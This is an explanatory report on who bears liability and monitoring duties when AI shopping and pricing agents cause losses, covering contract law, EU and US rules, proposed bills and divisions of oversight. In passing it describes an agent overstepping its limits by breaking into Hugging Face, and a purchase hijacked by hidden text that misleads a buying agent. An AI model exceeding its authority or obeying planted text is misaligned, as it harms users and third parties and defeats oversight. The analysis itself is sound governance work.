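The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including automated exploitation of their services and harm to consumer protection. The Commission could interpret this to cover text that manipulates shopping agents, and perhaps agents that push prices up, but the DSA does not explicitly require marketplaces to look for either.

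### Who pays for 4,000 phone cases?

The seller's agent has ordered 4,000 cases instead of 400. The supplier wants its $8,000, and the seller wants someone else to pay.

Contract law favours the supplier. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, explains that nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an electronic agent can form a binding contract even if no person reviews it. Agency law, which makes an employer answer for an employee, doesn't help a seller that uses an agent either. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it, so the seller can't argue that the agent exceeded its authority, as an employer sometimes can with an employee.

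The seller might still argue that the order was a mistake. An American court may release a buyer from a contract if the supplier had reason to know of the error. An order ten times the usual size is some evidence that the supplier did, but the supplier could reasonably assume that the seller was stocking up for a holiday.

Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led one trader's program to sell at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. Most of the judges held that the exchange had no right to reverse them. To decide whether the trader knew of a mistake, they looked at what its programmer had known when he wrote the program. That test suits a program with fixed rules better than an agent whose decisions nobody wrote in advance. Singapore published a discussion paper on liability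 for agents in May 2026, which does not change the law.

After paying the supplier, the seller could sue the vendor for *negligence*, failure to take reasonable care. The seller would have to show, for example, that a careful vendor would have included a cap on orders and that the cap would have prevented the loss. The vendor would reply that the seller never asked for one. But American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, especially between firms that have a contract. The seller's claim would then depend on what the vendor promised. A claim against the laboratory would be even weaker, because the seller has no contract with it.

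Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed. But that case concerned a death, and product liability usually does not cover purely financial losses, such as those of a business that has bought too much stock.

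The loss therefore normally stays with the seller, even if the vendor's product had no working cap.

The law gives more protection to outsiders who rely on the deployer's agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for incorrect information from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Vendors may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring tools had acted as the employer's agent and could be liable for discrimination.

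### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a person harmed by an agent may be able to claim against both the agent's vendor and the laboratory that built the underlying model. They can also claim if a software update caused the defect, or if the maker failed to supply a necessary security update.

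The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant records to a claimant with a plausible case, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can make a similar presumption if the defect is excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. A developer that keeps no logs may therefore be worse off in court than one whose logs show a careful system.

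But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. They cannot claim for purely financial losses or for damage to property used only for work. If a personal assistant deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim for the lost data. The phone-case seller could not claim for the ordering error or the hijacked purchase, and neither could shoppers who paid too much.

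A marketplace can be liable in limited cases, such as when it presents a product in a way that makes consumers think it is the seller. The directive does not make the marketplace liable for a visitor's agent. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. National law still governs negligence claims.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the ordering error, neither the vendor nor the seller could use this defence.

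AB 316 removes this excuse without creating a new right to compensation. The claimant must still prove everything the ordinary law requires, and a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. If a fraudster hijacked the agent, the vendor could blame the fraudster or a seller who removed the supplier limits, or argue that the attack was too new to foresee.

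That may be difficult when an agent breaks into a computer, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which Amazon sued Perplexity, generally requires intent. Intent is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. Dickinson Wright describes two early lawsuits against OpenAI over its agents and products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, brought one under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general brought the other, which also names Sam Altman personally. No court has yet ruled in either case on how far a developer is liable for an agent's conduct.

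### Payments that nobody approved

A customer can also try to recover a stolen payment from the bank. In the United States, a consumer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft normally loses no more than $50. The rule covers payments that another person makes without the customer's authority, but generally not payments by someone to whom the customer gave the card or password.

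This is hard to apply to a hijacked agent. If the agent is treated like a person the customer trusted with the card, the exclusion may apply. If it is treated as only a tool, the payment may count as the customer's own. The customer's best argument is that the fraudster made the payment by taking control of the agent, but courts would have to extend older rules to accept it. Businesses usually have less protection than consumers, and a business's bank can often refuse a refund if the bank followed an agreed security procedure.

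Under EU law, liability for a payment depends on whether the payer consented to it. If not, the bank must refund the customer, who may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Business customers can agree to less protection. A seller who told an AI agent to buy from any supplier for up to $1,000 has arguably consented to an $880 purchase from a fraudster. If the seller had limited the agent to named suppliers, that limit would show that the purchase was unauthorised.

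The United Kingdom goes further for bank transfers. Since October 2024, it has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most people and very small businesses tricked into paying a fraudster, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so both have a reason to look for fraud, although each gains only half of what its own checks save. The rules cover cases where a fraudster deceives a person, but don't specify whether deceiving that person's AI agent also counts.

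### When several firms' agents cause the harm

Liability law works best when one firm's mistake causes one victim's loss. Suppose the order for 4,000 cases sets off a cascading error, in which a rival's agent orders early, the supplier's agent raises its price, and the rival loses $3,000. The rival would have to trace its loss back through the supplier to the first seller's false stock count and show that someone should have foreseen the whole chain of events. Even then, it might still not recover the money, because its loss is purely financial and it has no contract with the firms behind the mistake.

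The AI Act has a similar problem. A provider must report an incident once it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Gardhouse and colleagues note that harm may come from a combination of the model, outside tools and several firms' systems, with the evidence spread among them. Each provider may honestly conclude that it has too little evidence to report. Article 72's requirement to study interactions with other AI systems should help, but a provider can study only the interactions it can see.

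Courts also have to divide liability among the firms that contributed to a loss. Suppose a court finds one agent's vendor 50% responsible for a $30,000 loss, another agent's vendor 30% and the marketplace 20%, and the first vendor is bankrupt. If each firm owes only its own share, the victim recovers $15,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full $30,000 from either of the two solvent firms, which must then try to recover part of it from the other firms. The Product Liability Directive uses joint and several liability, and California uses it for financial losses but not for pain and suffering.

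Joint and several liability protects victims when a vendor can't pay. But it also makes the marketplace, which was least to blame, an obvious party to sue, and this gives the marketplace another reason to keep outside agents away.

No way of dividing the bill helps if nobody did anything wrong, which is possible in both congestion and the parallel price rise.

### What the contracts say

Firms can agree in advance which of them will bear a loss, and AI laboratories often use their terms to pass it to customers. OpenAI's June 2026 *Service Terms* make people who build custom versions of ChatGPT "solely responsible", as between them and OpenAI, for the actions and settings they enable. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which apply to shops that supply product data, cap OpenAI's total liability at $1,000 and require the shop to *indemnify* OpenAI, which means covering its losses from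 certain claims.

As of January 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require Anthropic to comply with "all laws applicable" to providing the service, and the customer to comply with those applicable to using it. A vendor that builds a pricing agent on Claude therefore has to work out for itself which laws govern pricing. Customers also have to follow Anthropic's usage policy.

Newer terms of service address agents directly. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that on 30 September 2026 OpenAI added responsibilities for users of its autonomous agents, which it calls Dots. Users must give the agents clear instructions, set limits and monitor them, and are liable for the agents' transactions. Dickinson Wright describes a similar change by a large, unnamed provider, and warns that laws are increasing businesses' liability while contracts reduce that of their vendors.

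These terms bind only the parties to them. Suppose the seller's agent floods a supplier's website with requests and causes $50,000 of damage. The supplier never accepted the laboratory's terms, so they can't take away its right to sue the laboratory. If the supplier wins and the vendor had agreed to indemnify the laboratory, the laboratory pays the $50,000 and then claims it from the vendor. If the vendor's assets and insurance cover only $10,000, the laboratory bears the other $40,000.

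Some laws also limit the contract terms a company can impose on its customers. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company can't use its terms to exclude liability to an injured person. Consumer law may invalidate other unfair terms, but a small business usually has less protection, even if it had no more chance to negotiate than a consumer.

The seller needs a contract in which the vendor promises working caps, access to logs and prompt help after a bad purchase. These promises would reduce the number of losses, while a clause making the seller "solely responsible" would only determine who pays for them.

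### Bills in the US Congress

The United States has no federal law on liability for AI agents. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its main provisions:

- An operator, the bill's term for a firm or person that runs an agent, would face liability if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage.
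- A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards.
- The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either of them.

The bill would make it easier to hold a developer liable. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the developer intended a break-in, only that it had reason to know of the danger and failed to take reasonable precautions. The test for operators is less clear, because it is odd to ask whether software was reckless. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley wanted users to be liable when they deploy agents recklessly, which is a more workable test.

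The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the ordering error or the price rise. It had not become law by November, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation. An earlier U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, is broader. The *AI LEAD Act* of 2025 would set liability standards for developers and deployers of AI products and restrict contract terms that limit liability.

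Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would regulate the relationship between agents, users and platforms. Warner, a Democrat, introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July after publishing a draft in June, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill covers agents that act for consumers on large platforms. Warner's office (2026) says in a summary that these agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty.

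FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* describes the June draft in more detail. An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and keep records that the user could review in real time. The provider could not pass the user's authority to another agent without specific consent, and no contract could waive its duties. A platform could block an agent only if the agent was unregistered, the agent repeatedly enabled malicious activity, or the user withdrew consent. A platform with its own agent would have to give rival agents equivalent access.

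Those rules would largely settle the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity by giving agents access in return for identifying themselves. They would also prevent a provider from using its terms to escape responsibility. The Hawley-Murphy bill apparently has no such provision. But a duty of loyalty is owed only to the user. A loyal pricing agent would try to get its owner the highest profit, so the duty would not protect shoppers.

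In the House, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a narrower bill in September. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for identifying agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies seeking new federal contracts to meet them.

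### Duties and start dates

| Duty | Responsible party | Legal force | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the most capable models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (AI Act, Article 55) | Model developer | Binding in the EU | 2 August 2025 |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with AI (AI Act, Article 50) | Agent developer | Binding in the EU | 2 August 2026 |
| Provide logs and means of oversight, monitor after sale and report incidents (AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 72 and 73) | Agent developer, if the agent is high-risk | Adopted in the EU but not yet applicable | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
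| Follow instructions, oversee the agent and keep logs (AI Act, Article 26) | Deployer, if the agent is high-risk | Adopted in the EU but not yet applicable | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Act on reports of illegal listings (DSA) | Platform | Binding in the EU | 17 February 2024 for most platforms |
| Compensate individuals for harm from defective software | Agent developer, and the model developer if its model was defective | Binding through national laws in the EU | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
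| Answer a claim without blaming the AI's autonomy (AB 316) | Developer or deployer | Binding in California | 1 January 2026 |
| Refund payments made without the customer's consent | Bank or other payment firm | Binding in the EU, with weaker protection for businesses | January 2018 |
| Bear losses assigned by commercial terms | Usually the customer | Binding only between the parties | When the customer accepts |
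| Take reasonable precautions against hacking (Hawley-Murphy bill) | Developer and deployer | Proposal | None |
| Register agents, act loyally and keep records (Warner bill) | Agent developer | Proposal | None |
| Admit registered agents (Warner bill) | Large platforms | Proposal | None |

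## Which divisions of duty have been proposed, and how do they compare?

Few binding duties apply to an ordinary buying agent, so contracts and voluntary guidance largely determine who monitors it. Some proposals put most of the monitoring on developers, some on deployers and some on platforms. A layered division instead gives each firm the part of the job it controls.

### Developers first

A safeguard built into a model protects every customer who uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the laboratory that develops a model can stop it from revealing its training data or producing prohibited content more reliably than vendors could by each adding their own safeguards. Developers also know a model's weaknesses best, which NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), drawing on a US government consultation, counts among the good reasons to hold them accountable.

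Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, cites a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for testing and auditing the most capable models, and for blocking or reversing the release of any that fall short of safety standards. Wang finds the same approach in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company sets its own danger thresholds, writes risk reports and decides whether to deploy. These proposals mainly address catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so a model could pass every test and still make less serious errors, such as mistakenly ordering 4,000 phone cases.

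*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies more directly to the marketplace example. It places responsibility on the agent's "wrapper", or harness, as a stand-in for its designer's intent. The model only recommends actions, so the wrapper is responsible for accepting them and for rejecting false results from its tools. The vendor would therefore be responsible for the hijacked purchase, even though the hidden text misled the laboratory's model.

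Developers can't foresee every use, which weakens this position. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some risks arise only once an agent has particular tools in a particular business, so someone has to keep managing risks after the sale.

### Deployers first

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, told NTIA that regulators should focus on the operators of algorithms, because operators make the decisions that matter most to society. Wang develops a similar argument for AI agents in businesses. He asks who should have final authority to approve, delay or refuse a high-impact action and be responsible for justifying the decision later.

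Wang proposes dividing authority by the type of decision. The model's provider would decide whether to release a dangerous capability, because it sees the evidence first. The deployer would decide whether a particular action goes ahead, because it knows the circumstances and bears the consequences. For example, if an agent is about to send a confidential document to an outside law firm, the provider can't tell whether the business has approved that firm. Both parties would have to agree to an action that raises both kinds of risk.

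One objection is that businesses can't see a model's hidden faults. Wang replies that providers should therefore disclose more, but that this does not entitle them to decide a customer's transactions. He compares official frameworks from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and finds that none gives model providers final authority over a business's actions.

Wang scores the two models of authority on six criteria. Deployer authority scores higher on five, including knowledge of the context and bearing the consequences, and provider authority scores higher only on seeing dangerous capabilities early. The scores are his own judgements and are unweighted, so the total reveals little about which criterion matters most. He acknowledges that the paper is close to Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, a scheme for recording approvals and evidence, and that this may bias him towards deployers.

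Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. He takes this as a reason to give deployers more authority, but it is an equally good reason to make their suppliers share the responsibility.

The main difficulty for monitoring is that someone with the right to decide on an agent's action may not be able to notice it. The phone-case seller already has the right to refuse an order for 4,000 cases, but the agent places it while the seller is asleep. Wang's examples are businesses with approval chains and auditors, which a small seller lacks.

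### Platforms first

Most support for this position comes from writers on platform liability in general, such as Spier and Van Loo. The best argument for applying it to agents is that a marketplace can protect every buyer by removing one malicious listing, without waiting for hundreds of vendors to improve their software.

*Delegation Rights*, which deals with agents directly, proposes assigning responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. It divides responsibility between the agent's provider and the site the agent visits, rather than putting platforms first. The provider is responsible for actions beyond the agent's authority, missing logs and ignored rate limits, and may have to carry insurance or post a bond if its agents are high-risk. The site is responsible for careless authentication and interface security.

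The site's other duties are mostly about fair access. It must accept valid credentials, log its reasons for turning an agent away and not disguise favouritism as security. These duties would help settle a dispute like Amazon's with Perplexity, but they don't require a marketplace to look for hidden text or coordinated prices.

### The layered division in detail

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives the basic argument for layered duties. No single firm sees the whole system, so putting the full burden on one makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

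The most detailed layered proposal is the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents and suggests who should do what under each. The table covers seven of the principles. "Runtime checks" are checks that an agent still behaves as it did when its developer tested it. A dash means the companion report lists no separate duty.

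| Function | Model developers | Agent developers | Deployers | Cloud platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | – | Limit access to the current task; check and rate-limit tool calls | Fit the limits to the business; require fresh approval for anything outside them | Isolate the agent; restrict its access to files and networks |
| Identity | Document the model's origin and abilities; announce major changes | Issue credentials that prove who authorised the agent and for what | Set identity rules; renew credentials when the agent changes | Tie credentials to the machine, so that a thief can't use them elsewhere |
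| Audit records | – | Log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning; let users inspect the agent's actions | Protect logs from tampering; set alerts | – |
| Multi-agent stability | – | Set rules for how agents delegate and share information; study how errors could spread | Test how agents behave together | – |
| Runtime checks | – | Check new information before the agent stores it; save earlier states of its memory | Keep sessions separate; decide when to intervene | Isolate each session and clear its memory at the end |
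| Interruption | – | Build controls to pause, redirect and stop the agent that it can't tamper with | Decide what should trigger them | – |
| Human oversight | – | Build ways for the agent to pause and ask; relax approvals only on evidence of good performance | Match the type of review to the risk | – |

Agent developers and deployers have duties in every row of the table, cloud platforms in three and model developers in only one. Model developers have so few duties partly because the companion report leaves out most risks that are not specific to agents. Another of the report's principles also requires them to test models against attack before release. Agent developers and deployers would still do most of the work.

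The contributors compiled these duties from companies' documents, research and government guidance, and describe their findings as exploratory. The table is therefore good evidence of what large companies and governments consider sensible, but weak evidence that this division prevents more harm than another, because nobody compared the results of different divisions.

The "cloud platforms" in the table are cloud hosts such as Amazon Web Services, so the table has no column for outside sites such as the marketplace where the agent buys phone cases. The companion report mentions outside sites, for example when describing how they can verify an agent's signature, but gives them no duties of their own.

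### Who holds a shared duty?

When a duty crosses company boundaries, the companion report often assigns it by default to whoever performs a particular function. For example, whoever operates the orchestration layer must keep audit records and human oversight consistent across agents and companies. In the marketplace example, the vendor's orchestration layer passes the task to the buying agent, so the vendor would have to link the seller's permission to the final order. This rule suits the hijacked purchase well, because an investigator could get the whole chain of records up to the order from one firm.

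Another rule makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for stopping the agent and reversing its effects on that environment. That may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. The rule works for a coding agent that deletes files, since the firm running the machine can restore them from a backup. It does little for the ordering error, because the vendor and the cloud company can restore only their own machine, while the order is in the marketplace's records and the cases are on the supplier's lorry.

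Other shared duties are not clearly assigned to anyone. Monitoring must run independently of the agent, but the developer, the platform provider or a separate operator may supply it. The companion report also calls for tests across businesses that share models or tools, but does not name anyone to organise the tests.

### Singapore's framework for deployers

Under IMDA's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, and the framework advises them on what to get from the other parties. IMDA staff also worked on the companion report, so similarities between the two documents do not independently support either.

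Version 1.5, from May 2026, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It lists model developers, platform providers, system providers or app developers, tooling providers, deployers and end users. The main change is to separate platform providers from the firms that build the finished system. The marketplace is again hard to classify. It might count as a tooling provider if it offers agents an API, but an agent that uses a browser could shop there without any tool from the marketplace.

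IMDA advises deployers to settle the division of duties in their contracts, particularly on security, performance guarantees and data protection. If a contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether it can accept the risk. IMDA also advises deployers to ask for a separate identity token for each agent, access keys with narrow permissions, and logs of tool calls. If a product lacks these features, the deployer should look for another, build its own or give the agent less to do.

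A large retailer could follow all of this advice. The phone-case seller probably can't change the vendor's contract, but it can give the agent less to do, for example by letting it suggest orders but not place them. A contract between the seller and the vendor can't impose a duty on the marketplace.

The framework also shows how to divide duties inside a company. PwC Singapore uses three coordinated agents to draft sections of internal reports:

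- The owner of the project answers for whether the use is appropriate.
- A risk team advises on controls.
- The development team builds and monitors the system.
- The people who use a draft must review it first.

These roles are clear, but they all belong to one company, whose managers can settle a dispute about who should have acted, whereas a vendor and a marketplace have no common manager to do so.

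### Sorting agents by risk and ownership

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center base their proposal on the agent rather than the firms, and model it on medieval English law on animals. Weinstock told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that someone hurt by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but someone hurt by a wolf has nobody to sue. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes the full scheme.

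| | An accountable owner | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot; the owner corrects mistakes and pays for harm | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have modified; the law mostly tolerates it |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients; closer regulation, and the owner is liable | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents; regulators keep them away from anything dangerous |

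Weinstock suggests digital "dog tags" that record an agent's owner, permissions and abilities. For agents that nobody can trace to a person, he suggests legal liability like a corporation's, with insurance pools or public funds to compensate victims.

The scheme usefully draws attention to agents with no owner, which contracts cannot reach. But it mainly addresses who answers for harm, and it doesn't say which of several firms should watch an agent. The categories can also be hard to apply. Harvard Magazine presents the July attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, yet OpenAI owned those agents and could shut them down. They were closer to the pit bull category. Because nobody identified them for nine days, an identifying "dog tag" would have helped more than an insurance pool.

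### The three failures under each proposal

The table shows what each proposal would mean for the phone-case marketplace. Most do not discuss such an example, so the entries are inferences from their general rules.

| Proposal | Ordering error | Hijacked purchase | Parallel price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers first | The vendor caps orders but can't check the storeroom | The laboratory and the vendor check the same text; nobody has to check the supplier | Unwatched, unless one developer serves most of the sellers |
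| Deployers first, including Wang | The seller sets the cap and approves exceptions | The seller can refuse a strange supplier but can't see the hidden text | Each seller approves its own price; nobody watches the market |
| Platforms first | The marketplace sees a large but valid order | The marketplace removes the listing and holds the payment | The marketplace watches but may profit from high prices |
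| Companion report | The vendor and the seller both check the order | The vendor and the seller check the agent; nobody has to check the listing | Unwatched, because rival sellers share no orchestration layer |
| Singapore's framework | The seller is accountable and gets caps and logs by contract | The same, with no duty on the marketplace | IMDA names the risk but gives nobody a view of the whole market |
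| Berkman Klein | The agent has an owner, who answers for it | The owner answers, although a fraudster caused the harm | Every agent has an owner, but the harm comes from all of them together |

In the companion report, the vendor and the seller both check for the ordering error. The second check is useful if the vendor compares the order with past sales and the seller compares it with the stock in the storeroom, but it adds nothing if both rely on the stock figure that the model hallucinated. Under a developer-first rule, a second check for the hijacked purchase also adds nothing if the laboratory and the vendor scan the same text with similar classifiers.

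In the parallel price rise, only a platform-first rule puts the duty on a firm that can see every price on the site. The companion report acknowledges that agents could satisfy all ten principles and still cause harm that spreads to people with no part in running them, such as the shoppers here. *Operational Agency* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in assigning legal blame. It traces blame through the developer, the user and the agent, but concedes that it may have to include more parties when an agent picks up harmful strategies from thousands of others.

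### Does shared responsibility become nobody's?

The usual objection to layered divisions is that each firm will leave monitoring to the others. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) cites Tomašev and colleagues on the "problem of many hands", in which responsibility spreads across so many decisions that nobody can trace it to one party. *Agents of Chaos* finds that the problem is worst when agents trigger one another's actions.

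Vague sharing of duties can leave some checks undone and others duplicated. Suppose three firms could each run a useful check, no rule says which of them should, and each independently has an even chance of running it. In one case out of eight, nobody runs the check. Exactly one firm runs it in three cases out of eight, and two or three firms run it in the remaining half.

Assigning responsibility to one party on paper does not solve this. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), which discusses coding agents, cites Treude's analysis of 14 policy documents in which suppliers made users responsible for whether the output was correct and lawful. The terms named no mechanism for users to meet that responsibility, while the product's documentation describes the product as evaluating actions itself and recording the result as an approval. The conflict between the terms and the documentation becomes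 apparent only when something goes wrong.

Defenders of layered duties can reply that the problem is vague duties, not sharing them among several parties. The expert workshop behind *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* concluded that an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. It called for models of responsibility that specify who monitors an agent after release, who can suspend its approval and when a duty passes from one firm to another.

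For the ordering error, such a duty might read: "The vendor blocks any order above the seller's limit until the seller confirms it." An auditor could test it by submitting an oversized dummy order. The vendor would hold the duty by default and could transfer it only to a firm that accepted it in writing and passed the same test. The seller would have a separate duty to set the limit, so neither could claim it was waiting for the other.

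This reply works where the default holder can see the problem and act on it. For the parallel price rise, the holder would need access to rival sellers' prices, and neither the companion report nor Singapore's framework assigns that role to anyone.
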